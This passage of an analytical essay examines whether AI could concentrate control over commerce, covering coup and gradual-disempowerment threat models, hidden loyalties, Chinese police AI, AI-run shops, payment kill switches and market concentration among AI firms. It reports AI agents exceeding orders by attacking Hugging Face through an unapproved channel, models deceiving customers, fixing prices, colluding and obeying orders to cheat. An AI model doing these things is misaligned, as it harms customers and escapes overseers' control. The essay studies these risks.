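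Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model has a similar gap, because it assumes that headquarters and the managers choose the ownership arrangement together to make themselves better off as a group. A government that seized the cafés would have no such agreement, and the managers might hide what they knew or stop trying. AI that could monitor their work would reduce this resistance, but it couldn't easily make them look for improvements that nobody had thought to measure.

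Still, Hayek's argument was about how well planning works, and a controller may not care much about that. The Soviet government directed most of the country's production for about six decades, with chronic shortages and much waste. Premise 5 is easy to satisfy if "enough" knowledge means enough to keep factories running and the army supplied. AI could make such a system less wasteful and so easier to maintain. The evidence does not show that AI could direct a rich and changing economy as well as markets do. There is stronger evidence that it could direct single firms and closely connected industries.

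Excluding someone from commerce takes far less knowledge than directing an economy. To cut off a judge, American officials needed only to list her name and a few identifying details. They didn't have to know what she bought or how much she valued it. Shops went on setting prices and ordering stock, so the government could exclude her without losing the benefits of everyone else's local knowledge.

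Exclusion can also be a crude way to direct an economy. A government could stop production of a banned drone by blocking payments to anyone who made it, and leave prices to move the workers and materials to other uses. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that a headquarters can withhold access to its whole network, whereas a manager can withhold only her own assets, so the threat of exclusion could also make firms follow a plan. But a controller who excluded large numbers of firms would have to know who depended on each one's screws, software or spare parts, and would then face Hayek's problem again.

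## Whether control could run without willing people

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government in Moscow. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. A controller who could block any payment and plan any factory's output might face the same difficulty, because people would still have to carry out the orders. Premise 6 is that AI could do enough of their work to remove this difficulty.

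### Soldiers and officials who can't refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help people seize power. A leader could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems trained to obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company could train hidden loyalties into systems that other people rely on. A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup.

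In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar explained how a hidden loyalty could last. The head of an AI company could tell its models to build the same loyalty into their successors, and each generation would pass it on. The company would sell its systems to the government and the armed forces, and its head would later use them to take over. A head of state could act more openly, by insisting that the government's AI systems obey him instead of the constitution. As these systems replaced civil servants and court staff, fewer people would be left to object or expose the plan.

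A simple calculation shows why a large staff makes secret or shocking orders risky. If an order needs the help of 1,000 officials, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that nobody does is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000.

With ten officials it is about 90%. A thousand copies of one AI model are not independent in this way, because they share the same training. If one copy obeys an order, the others probably will too. But if the model refuses, a ruler who has dismissed his human staff may lose his whole workforce at once.

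Hadshar also thinks people would lose their bargaining power. A government can't take a worker's ability to work and give it to someone else, even if it locks her up, so it has some reason to keep her content. AI would let the rich turn money into labour far more easily. A billionaire who wants 10,000 extra staff now has to find people who have the right skills and are willing to do the job. With capable AI, he would mainly need more computing power.

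This could happen without a coup. In Hadshar's gradual version, elections continue, but biased AI systems help the parties choose their candidates, and voters without jobs pick whoever offers the best benefits. A few oligarchs make the decisions that matter. Most people might dislike this if they understood it, but change is so fast and the public debate so confused that they can't organise against it. Hadshar says she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its current level. Her argument depends on future systems that can do most or all human work.

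Human refusal has also been a weaker safeguard in commerce than in coups. Dutch officials demanded ruinous childcare repayments from innocent parents, and a Slovenian bank closed a judge's account when the law apparently didn't require it to. Turning down a payment is routine office work, and the clerk rarely meets the person it hurts. Replacing people with AI would therefore remove less protection against exclusion from commerce than against violence. But a controller who wanted to stop people using cash or illegal markets would eventually need force too, because someone would have to raid the markets.

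### An economy with no human in charge

In these scenarios a person commands the machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of the economy without anyone seizing it and without any AI system plotting against them.

The argument starts from the premise that economies mostly serve people because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. A woman can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because her own work gives her money to spend. If AI did most of the work, much less money would reach people like her, and businesses would have less reason to produce what she wants.

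Competition would push firms to let AI make decisions even if their owners disliked the result. A company that insisted on human approval for every investment or choice of supplier would be slower than rivals that let AI decide. People would also stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, which would make the machines more necessary.

Governments could become less responsive for a similar reason. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments with rentier states, which are funded largely by sources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens' taxes. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less need to educate its people or listen to them. If machines also did the policing, it could worry less about angering the families its officers came from.

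In the milder outcome, people might still be well off but have little influence over what the economy produced. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until food and housing became unaffordable. The woman wouldn't be on any list and her card would still work, but she couldn't afford what she needed. Control would be spread across many AI systems, so there would be no single controller to overthrow.

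Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. In them every change makes the next one worse, while real societies also contain forces that slow or reverse a trend. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention opening a door that people then decide whether to walk through. Expectations can change events too, as when customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing ruin it by withdrawing their money. Fear of advanced AI could similarly cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

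Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the process and stop it. They argue that companies profiting from AI would use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would also weaken the institutions that might resist. The disagreement is partly about timing. A strike works only while an employer needs the strikers, so people who wait until machines can replace them will have lost their strongest means of resisting.

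Fast progress would leave people less time to act. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. It compares the difficulty to handling the past hundred years of inventions if everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but doesn't estimate how often resistance would succeed. British ministers dropped compulsory digital identity for workers after a public outcry, but unrest can also give a government a reason to buy better tools of control.

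### Facial recognition and police hiring in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied how local authorities in China responded to unrest. They used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases by the police and other security agencies from facial-recognition companies.

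Police in places with more unrest bought more facial recognition in the following quarter. It is harder to establish whether the technology worked, because police buy it where they already expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused protests.

The researchers used the weather to get round this problem. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, conditions like thunder, rain and poor visibility help predict whether it will occur in a particular prefecture, an administrative area below the province. The researchers estimated how much unrest the local weather would normally lead to, then tested whether the same weather led to less unrest where security agencies had already bought more AI.

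Weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect in places whose stock of police AI was one standard deviation larger (a standard deviation is a common measure of how much places differ). A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by about half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, didn't reduce unrest either, which suggests that the result wasn't just because some places had more modern governments.

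A year after buying AI, local police forces also hired significantly fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits did desk jobs instead of patrols. This is direct evidence that machines can replace some of the labour that coercion needs.

AI only partly replaced police, because hiring fewer recruits is different from dismissing existing officers, and officers still had to act on what the software found. Local authorities also chose how much AI to buy, so other changes in policing could explain some of the effect on unrest. Beraja and colleagues checked one of these, past police hiring, and found that it made almost no difference. They don't claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

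The purchases also improved the technology, so a government that buys tools of repression can help to pay for better ones. Two years after winning their first security contract in a place with recent unrest, companies had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, including products for ordinary businesses.

### What happened when AI ran a shop

A controller who wanted to automate commerce would need AI that could deal with customers and suppliers. In *Project Vend*, the AI developer Anthropic let a version of its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model, released in February 2025, run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock and set the prices, and staff from Anthropic's partner Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, filled the shelves.

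The shop lost money. Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and sold tungsten cubes for less than they cost. Employees talked it into discounts and free goods. At one point it claimed to be a person and said it would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer.

Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5 (released in May and September 2025), eliminated most of the loss-making weeks, according to Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025). These models also had better software and stricter procedures, so the models alone don't explain the improvement. Customers could still fool them. Claudius nearly signed an onion contract that American law forbids, and offered an employee a security job for less than the minimum wage.

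Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager to enforce discipline. The manager reduced discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model, so it shared many of Claudius's weaknesses. A controller could have the same problem if copies of one model both did the work and checked it.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested AI agents as both customers and businesses in a simulated market. The models included GPT-4o from 2024 and GPT-5 from 2025. The best models came close to the ideal result when they could easily find the right sellers, but did worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer, which made a fast reply worth 10 to 30 times as much to a seller as better quality. Anthropic has since tried its own marketplace, according to *Anthropic's Three Experiments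 Letting Claude Do Business* (2026).

AI models' eagerness to please may not last. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported on a simulated vending business run by the newly released Claude Opus 4.6, which had been told to make as much money as it could. The model earned more than earlier ones, but it also promised a customer a refund that it never paid and arranged with competitors to fix prices. An AI clerk that follows its goal regardless of a customer's complaints would be much more useful to a controller trying to exclude her than one she could persuade to give in.

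The real shop still depended on people, who delivered goods, approved purchases and stepped in when something went wrong. Staff once convinced Claudius that they had elected a colleague named Mihir as chief executive, and the organisers had to take back control. Someone who had replaced most of his staff with AI might not have anyone to step in.

### Agents that exceeded their orders

During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents in security tests had broken into outside organisations' systems without permission. In the largest case, in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that they had exchanged messages and files through a channel OpenAI hadn't approved.

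These incidents make part of the loyalty argument more believable. A very large group of agents can apparently divide up a complicated task without managers, meetings or wages. But OpenAI hadn't ordered the attack, and it took the company about a week to work out that its own agents were responsible. A ruler who replaced his soldiers with such systems would no longer fear soldiers refusing an order on moral grounds, but the systems might do something he never ordered.

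METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. They weren't trying to seize power. Developers may also learn to keep agents within their limits, and a government could use the same methods to make its own agents more obedient. Until developers do, poor control makes premise 6 less plausible for a human controller, but it makes the version with an AI controller harder to dismiss.

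### Teaching the machines to refuse

If AI replaces the people who might refuse, developers could try to train it to refuse as well. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help with one even at Anthropic's request. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, says the company won't allow them to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion", which comes close to ruling out the power to exclude.

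Such rules could be a stronger check than human conscience, since every copy of a model might refuse at once. But the developer can change the rules, or a government might demand a version without them. Anthropic's constitution doesn't cover some of the company's specialised models. An open-weight model's trained parameters are public, so anyone with enough skill can retrain it to ignore its original rules.

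To refuse, a model must also recognise what it is taking part in. It might refuse to plan a coup but agree to match a list of customers with a list of names, which is ordinary compliance work. A ruler could divide a campaign to exclude people into thousands of such tasks, and no single copy of the model would detect the purpose.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how readily people and language models refuse instructions to cheat. Participants told either a person or a model how to report die rolls, and higher reported numbers earned more money. When told to cheat as much as possible, the models were far more likely than the people to obey. Explicitly forbidding cheating made the models cheat less but usually didn't stop it entirely.

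Lying about dice is much less serious than helping a dictator, so a model that does the first might still refuse the second. The models in the experiment also predate Anthropic's constitution. Still, the result supports the loyalty argument's central claim, because the models carried out a dishonest order that many people refused.

Hidden loyalties are a separate problem, since a model with one could follow every published rule until it received a signal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that outsiders inspect AI systems for hidden loyalties before governments rely on those systems. The inspectors would need to be people, or AI systems from another developer, that didn't share the loyalty.

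### The people a controller would still need

Even software that carries out every order depends on people to keep it running. Technicians repair power stations and cables, replace broken parts in data centres and maintain the cooling, and skilled workers make the chips. If the chip workers stopped, a controller could go on using its existing chips for years, but a strike by grid engineers could shut its systems down within hours.

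Policing has a similar limit. A camera can identify a woman selling bread for cash in a banned market, but somebody still has to go there and stop her. The controller could freeze her accounts, but that would matter less to someone who already lives on cash. Capable robots and automated power stations and factories would weaken this limit.

The controller could still rely on some people. Rentier states use their income to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal, and a controller with AI could do the same with a few thousand technicians and officers while ignoring everybody else. Premise 6 therefore becomes easier to satisfy long before machines can do every job. How much easier it becomes depends on where the essential workers live. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes a proposal to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries, which would make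 it harder for one government to command or buy all the people it needed.

Excluding people from commerce, on its own, already takes few willing people, because banks can refuse payments automatically. The controller would need extra workers mainly to stop people getting around a refusal.

### Using payments to stop AI agents

Payment systems could also help people keep control of AI. An agent that can spend money can hire people, buy advertising or rent computers to run copies of itself. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, therefore suggests that cutting off an agent's money could work as a "kill switch". Peter Denton, who wrote the post, works in the Bank's payments operations. The blog publishes personal views, not the Bank's policy.

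Denton would start by registering every digital wallet that an agent controls. Regulators could limit how much each wallet spends and on what, and payment companies could flag unusual transactions or suspend an agent in an emergency. These controls would be easy to relax if agents proved harmless. They would also work on models that already exist, whereas many other proposals focus on the computing power needed to train new ones.

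The plan relies on payments being concentrated in a few networks, which Farrell and Newman described as a source of state power. Denton accepts that agents could use crypto-assets instead, but argues that they would usually have to convert these to ordinary money at an exchange, where regulators could still intervene.

An agent could also spend through a human accomplice. The Chinese debtor Gu got round his frozen account by using his parents-in-law's bank cards, and an AI agent might pay someone for the use of a card. A kill switch for payments also can't stop an agent that breaks into a computer instead of renting one, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. The switch would work best against an agent that needs to buy things from law-abiding businesses.

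Denton acknowledges that the remedy is itself a chokepoint. Limits on what a registered wallet may buy are the kind of restriction that critics fear in programmable money. To enforce them, a bank would have to know whether a person or a machine was behind each payment, which could mean more identity checks for everyone. Denton wants to protect people's existing control over their own money by applying the limits only to agents. That distinction would protect people less as they relied more on agents to shop and pay bills. If someone suspended the agent that pays a woman's rent, she could miss a payment even though her own account was still open.

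The kill switch would be most useful against a rogue AI system or a private group without influence over the payment networks. If the controller were a government, it could exempt its own agents and suspend those of its opponents.

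## Competition among AI developers and commercial gatekeepers

Denton's kill switch would work because most payments pass through a few networks, and a controller could use the same bottleneck. Premise 7 is that a customer refused by one supplier can't find another. This may be true in some parts of the economy but not in others. For example, a business that can change its AI model in a week may have only one supplier for the chips the model runs on.

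### How many companies can supply a good model

Only about four companies build the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that each has had a plausible claim to the best model at some point in the past two or three years. In early September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, with scores of 53, on the combined index that the company Artificial Analysis uses to score models. By the end of the month, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

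Open-weight models matter most to customers the big companies refuse to serve, because anyone can download one and its developer can't take it back. Goldstein and Salib put these models about six months behind the best models. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the average gap was about three months. The gap hasn't closed, though. Xiaomi says its best open-weight model scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026, about 12 points below the leader.

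The price of using AI models has fallen quickly. OpenAI's o3 model cost $10 per million input tokens (pieces of words) when it came out in April 2025, and the more capable GPT-5 cost $1.25 that August. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task.

Switching models is also fairly easy. A person can change assistants in minutes, though a company has to retest its software with the new model. Goldstein and Salib add that the models differ enough for some customers to pay for several at once, such as one for mathematics and another for writing code. So for most customers, premise 7 is false as applied to models.

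### Chips, machines and data centres

Customers have far fewer choices for the equipment that models need. The figures for chips below are the ones Stead and Hobbs gave.

| What a customer needs | Largest suppliers | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model | About four developers | Another developer or an open-weight model |
| AI chips | Nvidia, 83% by value in early 2026 | Chips from Google, AMD or Huawei, after adapting the software |
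| A factory for the most advanced chips | TSMC, around 90% | Samsung or Intel, after redesigning the chip |
| Machines to print those chips | ASML, 100% of the EUV machines | No other supplier |
| Rented computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, just over 60% of cloud spending in late 2025 | A smaller provider, usually after months of work |

EUV machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a chip. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship one to China, so Chinese manufacturers have had to make advanced chips with older machines, which takes more steps and spoils more of the chips. This shows that a large country can be excluded from a market. The exclusion works because China has no other supplier of EUV machines, whereas Russia could sell its oil to other buyers.

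Cloud customers have alternatives that they seldom use. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year, partly because of fees for moving data out and technical differences between the services. An EU law will ban switching charges from January 2027.

The cost of building data centres keeps most newcomers out. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. AI developers that can't spend on this scale rent computers from these companies and often take investment from them. Amazon, for example, invested in OpenAI's $110 billion funding round in February 2026, alongside Nvidia.

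Goldstein and Salib note that the big technology companies don't own or control OpenAI and Anthropic outright, and that Microsoft and OpenAI have often been in conflict. But an investor that also owns the computers can do harm without a majority of the shares. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* raises the possibility that a cloud company with its own models might favour them over its competitors'. Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their argument, though they agree that both markets look more concentrated than the market for models. Their case for competition therefore depends on chip and cloud suppliers continuing to serve all the competitors.

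### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If C is the cost of producing a quantity, and two firms would produce Q₁ and Q₂, the condition is

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the market for the most capable AI models to tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. Railways are the usual example, because a second track between two towns is very expensive and may carry no extra passengers. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, also saw features of natural monopoly in machine learning. Training a model is expensive but answering a question with it is cheap, so the average cost falls as the number of users grows.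 The developer of a popular model also collects more data from users, which could improve the model and attract still more of them.

Goldstein and Salib reply that the cost of training must be compared with the size of the market. They estimate that a model might cost $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run, and bring in more than $10 billion. By the strict definition, a second firm's training run is still a duplicated cost, but they argue that it is too small to keep a rival out.

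They also think that imitators can catch up cheaply, for two reasons. The first is that better methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every eight months. A model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $500 million to match eight months later and $125 million after two years. After six months, though, the saving would be only about 40%, so falling costs alone don't explain how imitators follow so closely.

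The other reason is that performance rises slowly with computing power. According to a formula that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a model trained with a tenth of the computing power has only about 12% more error when predicting text. An imitator that accepts a slightly worse model can therefore save most of the money. But a small difference in prediction error might determine whether a model can finish a difficult job.

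Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It reported spending just over $5 million to train its V3 model in late 2024, and V3 was much better than GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI over $100 million. Critics objected that DeepSeek's figure left out the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek did.

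They argue that developers now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This depends more on well-designed problems than on data from a large number of customers. They allow that users' data could become important again, since a model learning an electrician's work, for instance, might have to direct real people by video. But they doubt that the sheer amount of such data would matter more than well-designed training, and they see only weak evidence that it would.

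Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, expect concentration for a different reason. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so journalists and researchers earn little from what they produce, while companies with enough capital can turn that information into products. AI makes it easier to extract value this way, and in the extreme case wealth and information could end up with a single actor. They doubt that open models would prevent this, because the best closed models may stay ahead and making money from any model takes capital. The paper describes this mechanism but doesn't estimate how much concentration it would cause.

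So far the evidence favours those who are optimistic about competition among AI model developers. *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that several years of investigations and investment have not revealed lasting market power, and Barnett (2026) sees little basis for antitrust action at this stage.

But low profits don't rule out the power to exclude. In one of Goldstein and Salib's scenarios, four AI companies have automated about 6% of the world economy by 2045. Each takes in $10 trillion a year but keeps only 1% of it as profit because competition is so fierce. A customer refused by one company could go to the other three, but if all four refused her, their low profits wouldn't help her.

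### What automated research could do to a lead

80,000 Hours argues that a developer could pull far ahead by automating AI research. This argument is hard to answer with evidence about imitation, because imitators learn from models they can buy or download and from published methods. A developer that kept its best system for its own research would give them much less to copy.

Suppose two developers are six months apart, and the leader reaches a level of AI that makes its research four times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the same level six months later, the leader has made progress that would have taken two years at the old speed. If the rival also speeds up fourfold, it remains six months behind, but those six months contain four times as much progress as before. Even if Goldstein and Salib are right that rivals always follow within months, the leader might have a decisive advantage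 during those months. The gap would be smaller if research depended mainly on running experiments, because experiments need chips, and producing ideas faster doesn't provide more chips.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. In an outside test published in July, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

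The effect of automated research on the speed of progress isn't yet clear. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is faster than before 2024, but the rate has been roughly steady since then. If automated research had already allowed one company to pull far ahead of its rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI would probably not have been level in early September. A company could still pull far ahead later, since it could reach the decisive level without much warning in public test scores.

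### The firms between buyer and seller

Most people encounter concentrated power over trade through online shops and phones. Amazon makes about 40% of online retail sales in the United States. Shoppers can easily go elsewhere, but a small manufacturer can't easily leave because most of its customers still shop there. App developers depend on Apple and Google in the same way. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for preventing developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside its app store. Visa handles more than 60% of American debit card payments, according to a lawsuit the US Justice Department filed in 2024. The card networks' rules have already kept lawful games off sale.

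AI shopping agents could weaken these gatekeepers. An agent can compare every shop at once, and its choice doesn't depend on which website is most familiar. Using an agent also adds a new company to the transaction.

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to buy running shoes for less than €100. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, she signs a digital "mandate" with her limits on price and time. If she is present at the checkout, she signs a second mandate for the exact shoes and price. The card network and her bank receive a third, which shows that an agent was involved. If she later disputes the purchase, the signatures show what she agreed to.

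OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published a different system, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in the same month. The shop sends the agent the price, tax and delivery options, and the woman confirms the order. The payment company then issues a token, a substitute for her card number that works only at that shop, up to a set amount and for a short time. The shop charges the token through its usual payment processor.

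At least five parties can stop the purchase of the shoes:

- The agent's developer can refuse to serve her or leave the shop out of its results.
- The shop can reject the agent or the order.
- The payment company can decline to issue a token.
- The card network can refuse to recognise the agent. Visa and Mastercard have both created schemes for identifying agents that shops can trust.
- Her bank can decline the payment, as it can with any other purchase.

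Only the bank, the card network, the payment company and the shop can stop a customer from buying shoes herself. If an AI agent buys them for her, the agent's developer can also stop the purchase, and the card networks must decide which agents to trust. The limits on a token or mandate resemble programmable money, but the customer sets them and the shop receives ordinary money.

In *How to Count AIs*, the lawyers Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) go further, suggesting that agents should act through a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AI systems. A contract or payment would have no legal effect without a digital certificate identifying the company. The paper compares the scheme's way of tying each action to a human owner with the checks banks make on their customers. The scheme would help victims find out who was responsible for a harmful agent. But if a government could cancel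 the certificates, it could also stop a company's agents from trading anywhere that recognised the certificates.

There is little data on sales made through AI agents. Adobe reported that visits from AI services to American retail sites rose by almost 700% in the 2025 holiday season compared with a year earlier, but this growth started from a low base and measures visits rather than purchases. Amazon said in October 2025 that its shopping assistant, Rufus, was on course to add more than $10 billion a year to its sales. This is the company's own estimate, and because Rufus mainly helps people shop at Amazon, it is better evidence of Amazon's strength than of any threat to it.

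### Amazon's fight with Perplexity and Meta

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of secretly entering private accounts. Perplexity called the case an attempt to protect advertising and said its agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon's advertising revenue recently came close to $20 billion in a single quarter.

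In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon's store while the case continued. On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how the agent works. The agent takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for using the site. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The court therefore held that the customer, not Perplexity, had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal and Californian anti-hacking laws.

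The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. They wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

This victory was narrow. The court decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, and it said the result might be different for an agent that had more independence or whose servers contacted the shop directly. It left open whether Perplexity had broken Amazon's terms of service and, most importantly, didn't order Amazon to serve anyone's agent.

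On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an unauthorised agent had broken Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relied on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On 1 December a judge dismissed part of the complaint but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant for iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

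Amazon argues that an app that buys from other businesses should respect their decision not to take part. But in early 2026 small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products for its "Buy for Me" agent without asking them. Meta has also acted as a gatekeeper by barring rival companies' general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's business service, starting in January 2026.

The customer has lost little so far, because she can still visit Amazon herself. The block would matter much more if people did most of their shopping through agents. A large shop could then decide which AI companies were useful to customers, and a large AI company could decide which shops customers saw.

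### Landlords who shared a pricing program

The power to direct includes deciding prices. Rivals can hand that decision to a program they all use, so a market can have many sellers and still lack competition.

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their signed leases and empty flats, which the software used to recommend rents to each of them. Landlords could have the program accept recommendations automatically, and RealPage's advisers encouraged them to follow the rest. Some features made it easier to raise rents than to lower them. RealPage denied breaking the law.

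A made-up example shows why this could raise rents even if no single owner controls the market. Two landlords have 100 flats each and charge $1,500 a month. Each lets 95 flats and takes in $142,500. If both charge $1,650 and let 90, each takes in $148,500. But a landlord who raises the rent alone loses tenants to the other and lets only 80 flats, for $132,000. If both have raised it, one who goes back to $1,500 fills all 100 flats and takes in $150,000. Competition therefore tends to bring the rent back down. A program that advises both landlords and has both sets of figures can recommend $1,650 to each without the landlords speaking to each other.

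White House economists estimated in December 2024 that tenants whose landlords used such software paid about $70 a month more on average. By October 2025 more than two dozen property companies had agreed to pay tenants over $141 million to settle a separate class action.

RealPage agreed to settle with the Justice Department in November 2025. Under the proposed terms, its software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. The company must also remove or redesign the features that held rents up, and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage paid no penalty in this settlement and admitted no wrongdoing.

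Restricting shared data wouldn't stop programs that learn by themselves to avoid competition. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each copy received data on past prices and its own profits. The models weren't told to cooperate and couldn't send each other messages, but they still settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on prices, which were higher when the instructions stressed long-term profit without mentioning that a lower price brings in more sales.

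Real markets are more complex than a simulation with two sellers, but German petrol stations provide some evidence. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed, their profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. Claude Opus 4.6's price-fixing in the Andon Labs simulation suggests that newer models can reach the same result by agreeing on prices. In each of these cases the control is narrow. Tenants, for example, pay more, but the software doesn't decide who may rent a flat, and a landlord can stop using it.

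### What competition authorities have done

Authorities have acted mainly against companies that were powerful before the AI boom. American courts have found that Google illegally monopolised online search and, in a separate case, parts of the market for online advertising. In September 2025 the judge in the search case refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he banned exclusive contracts for its search engine and Gemini assistant and ordered the company to share some data with rivals. Two months later another judge rejected the government's claim that Meta had a monopoly in social networking.

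The Federal Trade Commission and 22 state attorneys general accuse Amazon of misleading advertisers about how its auctions set prices, according to Digiday's *Amazon’s auction trial puts agentic advertising’s trust problem in focus*. They say hidden surcharges reached 250% during major sales events, which Amazon disputes. New Jersey has also filed an antitrust suit against Amazon, Retail Insight Network reports. The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into Meta's exclusion of rival AI assistants from WhatsApp, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the policy.

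These cases move slowly. The government sued Google over search in October 2020 and got its remedy almost five years later. In a market where the best model changes every few months, a company that abused a large lead might do most of the damage before a court could respond. The WhatsApp cases are more promising, because authorities there acted within months and before the rivals had disappeared.

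Faster enforcement of competition law still wouldn't help someone whom every supplier has to refuse. Visa and Mastercard are competitors, and both stopped serving judges of the International Criminal Court. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are all American companies, so a US sanctions order would bind all four. If a court split Nvidia into three companies, the government could require the same export licences from each. Smaller companies might resist less, since they have less money for lawyers and more to fear from losing a government contract.

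Competition between companies in rival countries gives more protection against exclusion than competition within one country. A judge in The Hague who has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model can keep using it whatever the United States orders, if she has a computer that can run it. A Chinese dissident could do the same with an American one. Someone with five American suppliers may therefore be easier to exclude than someone with one American and one Chinese supplier.

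## Law, courts and rival states

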